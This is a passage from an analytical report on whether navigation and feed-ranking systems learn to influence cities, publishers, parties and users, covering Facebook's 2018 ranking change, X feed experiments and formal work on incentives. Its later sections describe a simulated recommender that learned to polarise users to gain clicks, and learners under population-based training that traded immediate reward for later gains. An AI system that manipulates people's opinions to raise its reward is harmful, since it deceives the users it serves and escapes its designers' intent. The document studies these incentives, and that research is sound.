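### Navigation data in city planning

Cities also use data and advice from the companies to make decisions. This influence is open, and cities often ask for it. Schade and colleagues note that Waze, which Google owns, has given local governments access to its traffic and routing data. They also warn that such data can be wrong. An artist in Berlin once made Google Maps show a traffic jam by pulling a handcart of 99 phones along the street.

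Green Light, Google's signal-timing project, recommends when traffic lights should change. Rio de Janeiro began using it in 2023, and it has since spread to three Brazilian cities. Google estimates that in September 2025 Green Light reduced stops by about 9% and fuel use by about 15% at 83 intersections. The company compared traffic before and after the changes at a sample of these intersections and extrapolated to the rest. No independent body has verified the figures. In a before-and-after comparison, a seasonal drop in traffic can also look like an effect of the new timings.

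Campo Grande, another Brazilian city, has used Google's estimates of local travel and emissions to set targets of cutting CO₂ emissions by at least 5% and average travel time on its main corridors by 15% by 2026. It tracks its progress with the same data. Google counts 108 Brazilian cities as partners in this work. The travel-time target is close to the feedback signal of a route service, so a change to the main corridors that shortened car trips would count as an improvement for both the city and the service. However, the tool also helps planners design streets for walking, cycling and public transport, and a city could use it to pursue those goals even if car traffic slowed.

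Mobility AI, a research programme Google Research announced in 2025, helps transport agencies at almost every stage of a decision. Its models estimate where trips start and end, and use sudden braking as an early sign of dangerous roads. Its simulations let planners test a new signal plan or a large construction project before carrying it out. The researchers have worked with Seattle on guiding traffic after big events and with Mill Valley, California, on evacuation plans. They also develop routing methods meant to make the whole network more efficient and reduce social costs, which would take some third parties into account.

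A service's suggestions can affect public decisions even if no one is manipulating the city and no one notices a traffic problem. If an app has sent drivers along a road for years, its traffic data will show a busy road, and a planner may assume that the traffic would be there without the app. The planner could check by comparing the app's data with counts from days when the app suggested other routes, but only the company knows which days those were.

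### From public decisions back to travel times

Public decisions show up in the traffic speeds that a route service records. Google Research relies on this when it uses traffic trends from Maps to evaluate transport policies, including New York's congestion charge. Since randomised trials are often impossible, the researchers use places with similar traffic patterns to estimate what would have happened without the policy. The example shows only the later part of the feedback loop, in which a decision changes the data, because New York did not introduce its charge in response to an app filling its streets.

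The evidence on decisions that apps did provoke is mostly testimony. Macfarlane told Communications of the ACM that when a city slows traffic on a street, the lower speeds enter the navigation app and its algorithm becomes less likely to choose that street. Berkeley's flowerpots are supposed to work this way, and her account fits what Google has published about its use of live speeds. She gave no measurements, though, and the accounts of Leonia and Newtown do not include app users' average travel time before and after each town acted. Some residents tried to get the same result without a public decision, by adding reports of accidents that had not happened directly to the app's data.

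Some traffic signals can react to traffic much faster than a town council, lengthening the green phase for whichever road is busier. Drivers, in turn, move to whichever route is quicker. Transport researchers study this as the combined problem of signal control and route choice. A well-known result is that every trip can get longer even when signals and drivers each adjust to the other in a sensible way.

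For example, suppose 900 drivers an hour choose between two roads that meet at a traffic light. The short road takes 10 minutes and could carry 1,000 cars an hour if its light were always green. The long road takes 12 minutes but has two lanes and could carry 2,000. Let *x* be the number of cars that take a road each hour divided by the number that can get through in its green time, and let the wait at the light be 0.5/(1 − *x*) minutes.

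If the light gives each road half the time, they can pass 500 and 1,000 cars an hour. Drivers spread out until neither route is quicker, which happens when about 416 of them take the short road:

$$10+\frac{0.5}{1-\frac{416}{500}}\;\approx\;12+\frac{0.5}{1-\frac{484}{1000}}\;\approx\;13.0\text{ minutes}$$

Now suppose engineers install a signal that divides the green time so that *x* is the same on both roads, which is a common approach. The waits are then equal, so the short road is always two minutes quicker. Drivers move to it, the signal gives it more green time, and this continues until all 900 are on the single-lane road with all the green time. There, *x* is 0.9 and the trip takes

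$$10+\frac{0.5}{1-0.9}=15\text{ minutes}$$

The new signal has added two minutes to every trip. A single driver who switched back to the long road would wait just as long at the light and need 17 minutes, so nobody does.

A service that guided all 900 drivers could cut each trip from 15 minutes to about 12.9 by sending everyone the long way, because the signal would then give that road all the green time and *x* would fall to 0.45. The gain would come from the city's response, as in the road-upgrade example, but it would arrive within minutes or hours. A service would still need to control most of the traffic, and any driver who ignored the advice would save two minutes by taking the short road. Even so, learned influence is more plausible with adaptive signals than with roadworks, because a company would not have to wait months to measure the benefit.

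### From travel times to a changed decision rule

A navigation app's suggestions can change because its data has changed, even if its decision rule has not. When Berkeley slows a street and the app stops suggesting it, the app may still be choosing the fastest route, as it did before. When a company removes a street from its map at a town's request, it has changed the suggestions by hand, and training has played no part. The influence would be learned only if the service sent traffic somewhere *because* earlier versions that did so had provoked a public decision that shortened its users' trips.

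No study discussed here shows this. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* describes how traffic and recommendations shape each other, but its simulations hold the services fixed, and the paper leaves their adaptation to future research. Macfarlane knew of no company that had changed its routing algorithms in response to the problems on small streets. Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside these companies, so the lack of evidence is only weak evidence that nothing of the kind has occurred.

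Most of the public decisions on record also have the opposite effect to the road-upgrade example. Closed streets, banned turns and lower speed limits make the diverted route slower or unusable. Road widening is not among the seven most common measures in the news articles. If training did capture how towns react, the routing system might therefore learn to keep traffic off streets where a closure is likely. This would still be learned influence, but residents would probably welcome it. Green Light and the corridor targets in Campo Grande are closer to the worrying case because they can make driving faster.

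*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) describes simulations in which a recommender deliberately steers drivers who learn from their own travel times on a Braess network. The recommender shows each driver a signal before they choose a route. The drivers use Q-learning: each keeps a running estimate of how good each route is after each signal, and usually picks the best one. The recommender cannot force anyone to take a route or directly change travel times, but its choice of signal determines which estimates a driver consults. If a driver has learned to prefer the shortcut after one signal and an outer route after another, the recommender can show the second signal to keep that driver off the shortcut. By choosing signals well, it could guide even large groups towards the lowest total travel time, and a larger set of possible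 signals gave it more ways to do so.

The result depends on drivers who are still learning and do not reason perfectly. In the standard theory of large road networks, fully rational drivers produce the same pattern of traffic whatever recommendations they receive. Carissimo and colleagues consider this hardly credible for real drivers, since Google Maps and Waze plainly influence where people go. But they present their scenario as a thought experiment, and its recommender can work out what each driver would do after each possible signal, which no navigation company can do.

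The researchers also chose the goal of reducing everyone's travel time and wrote the algorithm that selects the signals themselves. A route service with learned influence would have had to find a comparable way to influence people through its own training or through comparisons between versions. Those people would be a city's engineers and councillors, who see far more than a signal on a screen.

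## What ranking systems have done to publishers, political parties and voters

Publishers and political parties can adapt to a feed much faster than a city council can adapt to a navigation app. Their response could change the posts available for the feed to rank, and perhaps also what parties stand for. The best-documented case is Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed.

### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

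In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the managers in charge of its products a new aim. Until then they had tried to show each user the most relevant posts, and now they were to encourage contact between friends and relatives. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, described a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

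The new feedback signal was a points system called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or a message 30. Multipliers raised or lowered the score depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook then arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible. The weights did not distinguish congratulations from insults.

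The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. In surveys that summer, however, many users said their feeds had got worse.

### What publishers and parties told the company

That autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive content was now doing best. His example, a BuzzFeed list of things that white people say, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. If all those comments counted as significant, they were worth 480,000 points before any multipliers. BuzzFeed was struggling to reach people with its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that his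 staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He also had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018.

In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported similar complaints that they had heard from political parties on a trip to the European Union. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They claimed to try to avoid them, but added that "you use what works". The researchers had heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India.

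According to Hagey and Horwitz, some European parties also told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. This is the most serious claim in the documents, because it concerns what a party might do in government as well as how it campaigns. It is also one of the vaguest, with no party or position named.

A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) includes interviews with Polish parties. Anna Sikora, who ran social media for the left-wing party Razem, said her team had tried posting more in groups and making short videos, with little success. Without "blood", a post was likely to reach only people who already agreed with the party. The far-right Confederation party had few complaints, and the head of its social media team thought the party was good at emotional messages.

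Facebook's own researchers had said that publishers and parties were changing their posts to suit the ranking. Facebook answered a broader charge, replying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, argued that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, and that it is not. Both may be right, but neither addressed the researchers' claim. Lars Backstrom, the feed's vice president of engineering, came close to conceding that claim when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation.

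### What outsiders measured

A party that has turned nasty has an obvious reason to blame Facebook, so its explanation needs checking against its posts. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analysed the official pages of the main Polish parties for the Washington Post. A mix of positive and negative posts had done well before 2018, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to get large numbers of shares. The parties therefore seem to have faced the incentive they described.

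Their conduct fits the story less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, became more negative in 2015, when it lost power, which was before Facebook changed its ranking. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, Batorski's analysis covered only official pages, and much of the hostile campaigning took place elsewhere. The party that reported going from 50% to 80% negative may also have been a different one.

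Local Republican parties in the United States may have benefited from Facebook's algorithm changes, although Republican leaders met the company's executives in June 2018 to complain about the changes. Brad Parscale, a strategist for Donald Trump, saw them as a cover for suppressing conservative videos. In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) found that posts by local Republican parties received twice as many shares as those by local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022) puts the Republican total at nearly 1.7 million shares.

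Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports no matching rise on Twitter. This makes a general surge in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation, but the researchers had no access to the algorithm and would say only that it "seems possible" that the ranking change was responsible. The number of shares also depends on readers and on Facebook, so it could double without any change in what the local parties wrote.

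*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) comes closest to measuring the supply of political content. It uses 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023, drawn from a random tenth of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the trends before each ranking change and used it to forecast what would have happened without the change. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast in the year after the 2018 change, and 22.1% higher over four years. The number of political posts, however, hardly differed from the forecast.

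Zaman and colleagues interpret this as Facebook filtering non-political posts out of people's feeds. However, their data covers what pages and groups posted, not what Facebook displayed, so a more natural reading is that pages posted less about everything else. If the number of political posts stayed level while their share rose by 15.5%, the total must have been about 13% below the forecast. On that reading, the ranking change altered the supply by discouraging non-political posts, such as recipes and celebrity news, rather than by increasing political ones. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the forecast, and the first year included the American midterm elections. It also does not measure tone, which Peretti and the Polish parties had complained about.

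The evidence on the tone of news posts is reassuring. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) covers Facebook posts by news outlets in six countries. Negative news posts drew fewer reactions and comments than other news posts, and about as many shares. An outlet that posted more negative news to rank higher would, on average, have been making a mistake, though results varied widely between outlets and some may have gained. Negative news is also different from divisive content. BuzzFeed's list was not bad news, but it started an argument that ran to 16,000 comments.

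In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) conclude from Italian and American surveys that Facebook's 2018 change also contributed to more extreme views among voters and to affective polarisation, or dislike of people on the other political side. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) suggests that extra weight on comments and shares could have this effect by favouring more extreme content, which in turn attracts more comments and shares, so that the left and the right engage with increasingly different material. This mechanism is plausible but has not been measured. The change's effect is also hard to isolate in surveys because Facebook introduced it during a turbulent period in both countries' politics.

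### Experiments on Twitter and X

Experiments can isolate the effect of ranking on users much better. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

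The ranking algorithm selected political tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the chronological ones, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They also expressed much more anger (0.75), and the ranked tweets left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17). Participants said they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18), though across all tweets they slightly preferred the ranked selection.

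Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets people said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same, and so did readers' feelings about both sides.

The comparison covers a single moment, so it may miss some of the ranking's effect on third parties such as politicians and journalists. If they had already learned to write for Twitter's ranking, the chronological feed would have contained those tweets too. As Milli and colleagues point out, the long-term effect of the ranking could then be larger than the difference they measured. The changes in readers' feelings, however, might not last.

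In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile posts change how people feel about their political opponents. They recruited 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. As each feed loaded, a browser extension used a language model to flag political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others, while control groups saw their usual feeds.

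Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Compared with the control group, ratings were 2.11 points higher among those who saw fewer hostile posts (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and 2.48 points lower among those who saw more (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes, although both intervals come close to zero. Participants also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling through the more hostile feeds, but the survey afterwards showed no effect on their emotions.

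The experiment had no statistically significant effect on the time people spent on X or on how often they posted, liked or reshared. Flagged posts also drew no more engagement than other political posts. If these results hold, a system trained on engagement would gain little by favouring hostile posts over milder political ones. It might still promote hostile posts along with other political posts, because political posts in general drew more engagement than posts on other topics. But the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Participants who got extra hostile posts had a reshare rate of 1.07%, about twice the control group's 0.52%. This difference could be due to chance, but a platform with millions of users could detect and act on far smaller ones.

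The largest of the three experiments tested X's own algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. The results depended on which feed people had used before. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with asterisks marking those that are statistically significant.

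| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gauthier and colleagues think the two columns differ because of whom people follow. The algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological feed, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, while people who switched it off kept following the same accounts and so continued to see much of the same content. This could help explain why an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect from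 switching the algorithm off. The columns may also differ because people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with, for example in how much control they wanted. The researchers adjusted for things like age and education but could not rule this out.

The null result for affective polarisation may differ from Piccardi and colleagues' finding because the two experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to a particular kind of hostile post by 91%, while the experiment with the null result switched a whole algorithm that also added entertainment and removed news.

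The change in followers is the result that matters most for publishers and politicians. If the algorithm brings followers to activists and hides news organisations, a politician or publisher has a reason to post more like an activist. None of the three experiments measured whether any did. Each changed the feeds of at most a few thousand people, too few for a newspaper to notice in its figures.

### A company's decision or a learned effect?

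In March 2024, the US House of Representatives was considering a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app. TikTok showed American users a message urging them to call their representatives, and calls flooded congressional offices. The responsible committee approved the bill 50–0 that week, and the House soon passed it 352–65.

TikTok's managers had decided to try to influence policy through its users, and the company did so openly. Somebody wrote the message and picked the day, and the idea that calls to Congress might be useful did not have to come from a ranking model. Even if the company had tested several wordings and kept the one that produced the most calls, this would have shaped only the wording, and the managers would still have chosen the aim.

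A platform's managers can also change the ranking deliberately. In 2021, Facebook began to reduce political content in its feed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations then fell until 2024, and attributes the fall to the changes. Publishers seem to have adapted very little at first. Zaman and colleagues, whose data ends in 2023, found that the number of political posts by publishers was only about half a percent below forecast, and that the share of posts that were political did not change significantly.

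The 2018 change is harder to classify. Managers chose the points, models learned which posts would earn them, and publishers responded to the resulting rankings. In a white paper, Gilbert and colleagues call companies' strategic use of such models "human-driven RL" (reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards). A company could learn to influence publishers this way if its managers kept a ranking rule because of what it had led publishers to produce.

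Facebook's ranking formula for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) included a component called downstream MSI, which promoted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further along a chain of reshares. Staff had reported that publishers and political operatives were relying more on negativity and sensationalism because the ranking favoured reshares. In tests, reducing downstream MSI for posts about health and civic matters limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

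The rule survived because it raised the signal, partly by promoting content that publishers had made to suit it. This still falls short of learned influence. If Facebook estimated the trade-off with an A/B test, both groups of users would receive posts from the same publishers, who had already adapted to the rule. The test would measure what Facebook would lose by ranking those posts differently, but not what publishers would produce under a new rule. Once publishers have adapted to a rule, dropping it can lower the signal, even if nobody keeps the rule in order to influence publishers.

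The simplest evidence that could help tell these cases apart is a dated record of every weight and hand-written rule, with the reason for each. If a kind of post gains reach on the day somebody edits a rule, the increase was probably a person's decision, but if it gains reach after retraining with the rules unchanged, the model probably learned to promote it.

Facebook gradually reduced the weight of the angry emoji from five points to zero by October 2020, according to Stars and Stripes. This change can help show why angry posts did well. If it was because the models predicted those points, the posts' reach should have fallen once the points were gone, whereas a separate rule promoting angry posts would have kept working.

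The same approach could help explain the conservative tilt in X's feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a tilt towards right-wing content when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership may not be the cause. Someone with access to the system could compare conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted engagement. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, the cause would probably be a rule or weight outside the engagement model. If the difference disappeared, the tilt would come from what the model had learned about users.

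Neither result would show learned influence over politicians or publishers, because neither comparison covers what they wrote in response to the ranking.

### From feeds to policy

X's algorithm changed which policies some users thought most important, at least while they were using it. After switching it on, people were 4.7 percentage points more likely to say in a survey that they prioritised issues Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They did not change their party allegiance. It is unknown whether shifts of this size affect elections, or what politicians think they must promise to win them.

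The evidence that ranking changed parties' policies is what some parties told Facebook in private. Researchers could check these claims by comparing a party's Facebook posts before and after 2018 with its manifestos and parliamentary votes over the same years. If only the posts changed, the party adapted its campaigning. If its votes moved in the same direction, the claim would be more credible, although an election defeat or a new leader could also cause such a shift.

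Outsiders have a harder time studying whether these changes in turn raised the signal. Facebook could have estimated how many extra MSI points the pages that became more divisive after January 2018 gained from their new posts. The internal documents that journalists have described include complaints from these publishers and parties and warnings from Facebook's staff, but no such estimate.

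## Whether a learning system would find and use such influence

Because there are no published figures for what feeds or route services have gained by influencing third parties, researchers have mostly studied learned influence with diagrams, proofs and simulations. They distinguish between whether influencing the world would raise the feedback signal and whether a particular training process would learn to do it.

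In the road-upgrade example, the diversion shortens the average trip over a year, but a service that always gives everyone the fastest route would never learn to make it.

### Tracing a path to the signal

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. A square *decision node* represents what the system chooses, such as a route or a post. Round *chance nodes* represent things it does not choose directly, such as the weather or a reader's opinions. A diamond-shaped *utility node* represents the quantity the system is trained to increase. An arrow into the decision node shows information the system has when it chooses. Every other arrow means that one thing affects another.

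Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a simple test for diagrams with a single decision. The system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. In the road-upgrade example, one such path is

$$\text{routing}\to\text{traffic on local road}\to\text{city's upgrade}\to\text{local travel time}\to\text{average trip}$$

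The test requires both that the service can affect the variable and that the variable can affect the signal.

| Variable | Can routing affect it? | Can it affect guided trips? | Possible incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's upgrade | yes | yes | yes |
| Weather | no | yes | no |
| Waiting time of people crossing | yes | no | no |

The longer wait to cross the road is therefore a side effect that the service has no incentive to cause. But if long waits led residents to persuade the city to close the road to through traffic, the waits would affect trip times, and the service could gain by keeping them short enough to avoid a protest.

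An incentive is possible only if a path exists. Some choice of numbers would then create one, but the actual numbers may not. The test is to keep the best decision fixed but change the variable to what it would have been under a different decision. The incentive exists if this changes the expected utility.

Suppose the service must choose one routing setting and keep it for a year. The best choice is the diversion, with an average trip of 19.1 minutes. If the drivers still took the local road but the city responded as though they had not, there would be no upgrade and the average would be 22.4 minutes. The upgrade shortens the average trip, so the incentive exists. If only the first 150 days count, the diversion would average 20.6 minutes, and the best choice is to send everyone along the highway. An upgrade would then change nothing, because no guided driver uses the local road. The path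 is still in the diagram, but there is no incentive. If only the first 90 days count, the path disappears too, because the upgrade comes after the last measured trip.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that it requires knowledge of the causal relationships. The second limitation is serious for third parties, because an engineer who has never thought about the city's roads department will leave it out of the diagram, and the test will then show no incentive to influence it.

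### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) argues that a causal diagram of a recommendation system should include readers' opinions, even though the system does not observe them. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the pictures. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about the federal government. A diagram containing only what the system records would miss this difference. What people read can also change their opinions, so a path runs from a recommendation, through the reader's opinions, to later clicks.

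They define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a strategy to raise long-term engagement. They call it *learnable* if the system could gain by changing those opinions. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. A researcher can test for this in a simulation by training the system twice, with and without changeable preferences, and comparing the two decision rules, without having to look for an intention.

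Taken literally, the definition also covers a system that only adapts to changes in users' tastes. Suppose a recommender that only predicts the next click shows people cookery videos. Some of them develop a taste for cooking, and the recommender learns to show them more of these videos. It meets the definition because its decision rule differs from the one it would have learned if tastes were fixed, but training did not reward it for causing the change. Choosing recommendations that get fewer clicks now in order to get more later would be a clearer sign of learned influence.

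The simulation in the same paper produced that behaviour. A recommender made 30 recommendations to one simulated user at a time, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user clicked on left-wing posts 40% of the time and on other posts 10% of the time. Whenever a left-wing user received a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts rose by a random factor, up to 75%. In the same way, left-wing posts raised right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing posts. The researchers based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised.

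The recommender received one point per click and, like the simulated drivers described earlier, learned by Q-learning. Its discount factor was 0.999 per recommendation, so the last click counted for about 97% as much as the first. It could observe how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked on, but not the user's opinions.

A system could get more clicks by polarising people. If posts had no influence on the strong left user, 30 left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing post raised the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by a tenth of its current value. Seven right-wing posts would get only 0.7 clicks on average, but would raise that chance from 40% to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 recommendations, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

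The system learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, despite their low click rate, and spent the second half showing mainly left-wing ones. It did the opposite with right-wing users. The simulation had no polarising effect on centrists, and the system recommended what they already liked. The strategy also carried over to types of users that had not appeared in training.

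A much simpler rule did about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training consistently produced the manipulative strategy even though a safer one earned similar rewards. The similar rewards could also mean that manipulation added little here. But the simple rule polarised some users by chance during its random phase, so its score does not measure how well a system could do without any polarisation.

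The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, and they acknowledge that it provides little evidence of how user tampering would appear on a real platform. They also chose a form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best strategy, because a failure to find manipulation would otherwise have been hard to interpret. The experiment shows what can happen when influence increases reward and the training method accounts for rewards far enough in the future to find it. Many commercial systems, however, only predict the next outcome and retrain on the results.

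### Retraining on a changed world

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a prediction performative because it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Traffic forecasts are another of their examples. Practitioners usually respond to the resulting change in the data by retraining the model.

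Let *θ* be the model's settings, *D(θ)* the data that the world produces when the model is in use, and *ℓ* the prediction error. Retraining chooses the next settings using data produced under the current ones:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A method that took the model's own effect into account would solve a different problem:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

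During retraining, the data stay the same while the computer searches for better settings, so the search doesn't favour a setting for the way it would change the world.

An example adapted from the paper's biased coin illustrates the difference. Half of a feed's readers are keen on politics and, without the feed's influence, click on political posts 70% of the time. The feed shows posts more prominently to readers it predicts will click, so each percentage point by which its forecast exceeds 50% raises the keen readers' click rate by 0.2 points. The other half click 30% of the time without the feed's influence, and each percentage point by which the forecast falls below 50% lowers their click rate by 0.2 points.

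If the feed starts by forecasting a 50% click rate for everyone, keen readers click 70% of the time. The feed retrains and forecasts 70% for them, which raises their click rate to 74%. Retraining again raises it to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the click rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining would return the same model.

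But the feed would have a smaller error if it forecast 83.3% for keen readers instead of 75%. They would then click 76.7% of the time. The forecast would be 6.7 points too high, but the average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183 because the readers' behaviour would be less random. Ordinary retraining does not find this better forecast, because 83.3% looks too high on data in which 75% of keen readers click.

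Retraining follows only the direct gain in the derivative at the start of this report. The feed raised its readers' click rate from 70% to 75% through a feedback loop, without learning to influence them.

For some problems, the distinction between stable and optimal models matters little in practice. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the error function is well behaved and the data respond only mildly to the model, retraining converges and the two models are close together. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can otherwise be far apart. They developed methods that directly minimise the performative risk, which is a model's error on the data it brings about. A company that used such a method on its readers would build in the incentive that ordinary retraining leaves out. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of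 the field, a stable model is not in general optimal, nor an optimal model stable.

The road-upgrade example only partly fits this theory. It fits when every driver is on the highway, because nightly retraining then changes nothing even though a better arrangement exists. But the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A lasting road upgrade breaks this assumption, because the same diversion leads to 26-minute trips on the local road before the upgrade and 15-minute trips after it. The results therefore depend on what the service did months ago, which can matter when a company compares cities.

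Some recommenders, called contextual bandits, fall between prediction and planning. A contextual bandit tries different recommendations and learns which ones get the best response in each situation, but treats the next situation as unaffected by its choice. Gilbert and colleagues argue in their white paper that such algorithms cannot plan manipulation over longer periods. This is reassuring about the algorithm itself, but the argument does not cover whatever process chooses between versions of it.

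### What an outer loop can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests what happens when an outer loop selects among short-sighted learners. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs, as when a feed drives away the readers it predicts poorly. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if doing so would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough training and capacity, and otherwise *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. A revealed incentive may go unpursued because the behaviour is too hard to learn, so the paper uses tests simple enough to rule out that explanation.

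In one test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step. Both vary randomly around zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second reduces the total to about 1.25. The learner is supposed to predict zero for both, even though this gives a higher error.

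The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |
| Defected | −½ | −1 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates averages zero, while one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current reward counted, and tested whether the learner really ignored the future. It passed if it defected, even though defecting reduces its long-term reward.

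Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still as short-sighted and had the same goal, but many failed when populations were large and selection was frequent. In the prediction test, they gave up immediate accuracy to make later predictions easier, and in the game they cooperated.

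Selection can favour behaviour that brings later rewards, even when no individual learner looks ahead. If the outer loop adds up rewards over several rounds, cooperation does better than defection and spreads. An experiment with a different outer loop confirmed this, revealing the incentive only when the loop counted more than one round.

More surprisingly, population-based training also revealed the incentive when it selected after every round. The paper attributes this to a correlation between a learner's current and past behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already benefiting from that earlier move. This raises its score, so the outer loop keeps its current behaviour.

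Q-learning could make the same mistake without an outer loop. Its discount factor was zero, so it was supposed to consider only the current reward, but in 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated. This happened only when the researchers gave it a misleading first memory and started the game after a cooperative move; otherwise, it always learned to defect. The result is evidence that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it does not show that such failures are common.

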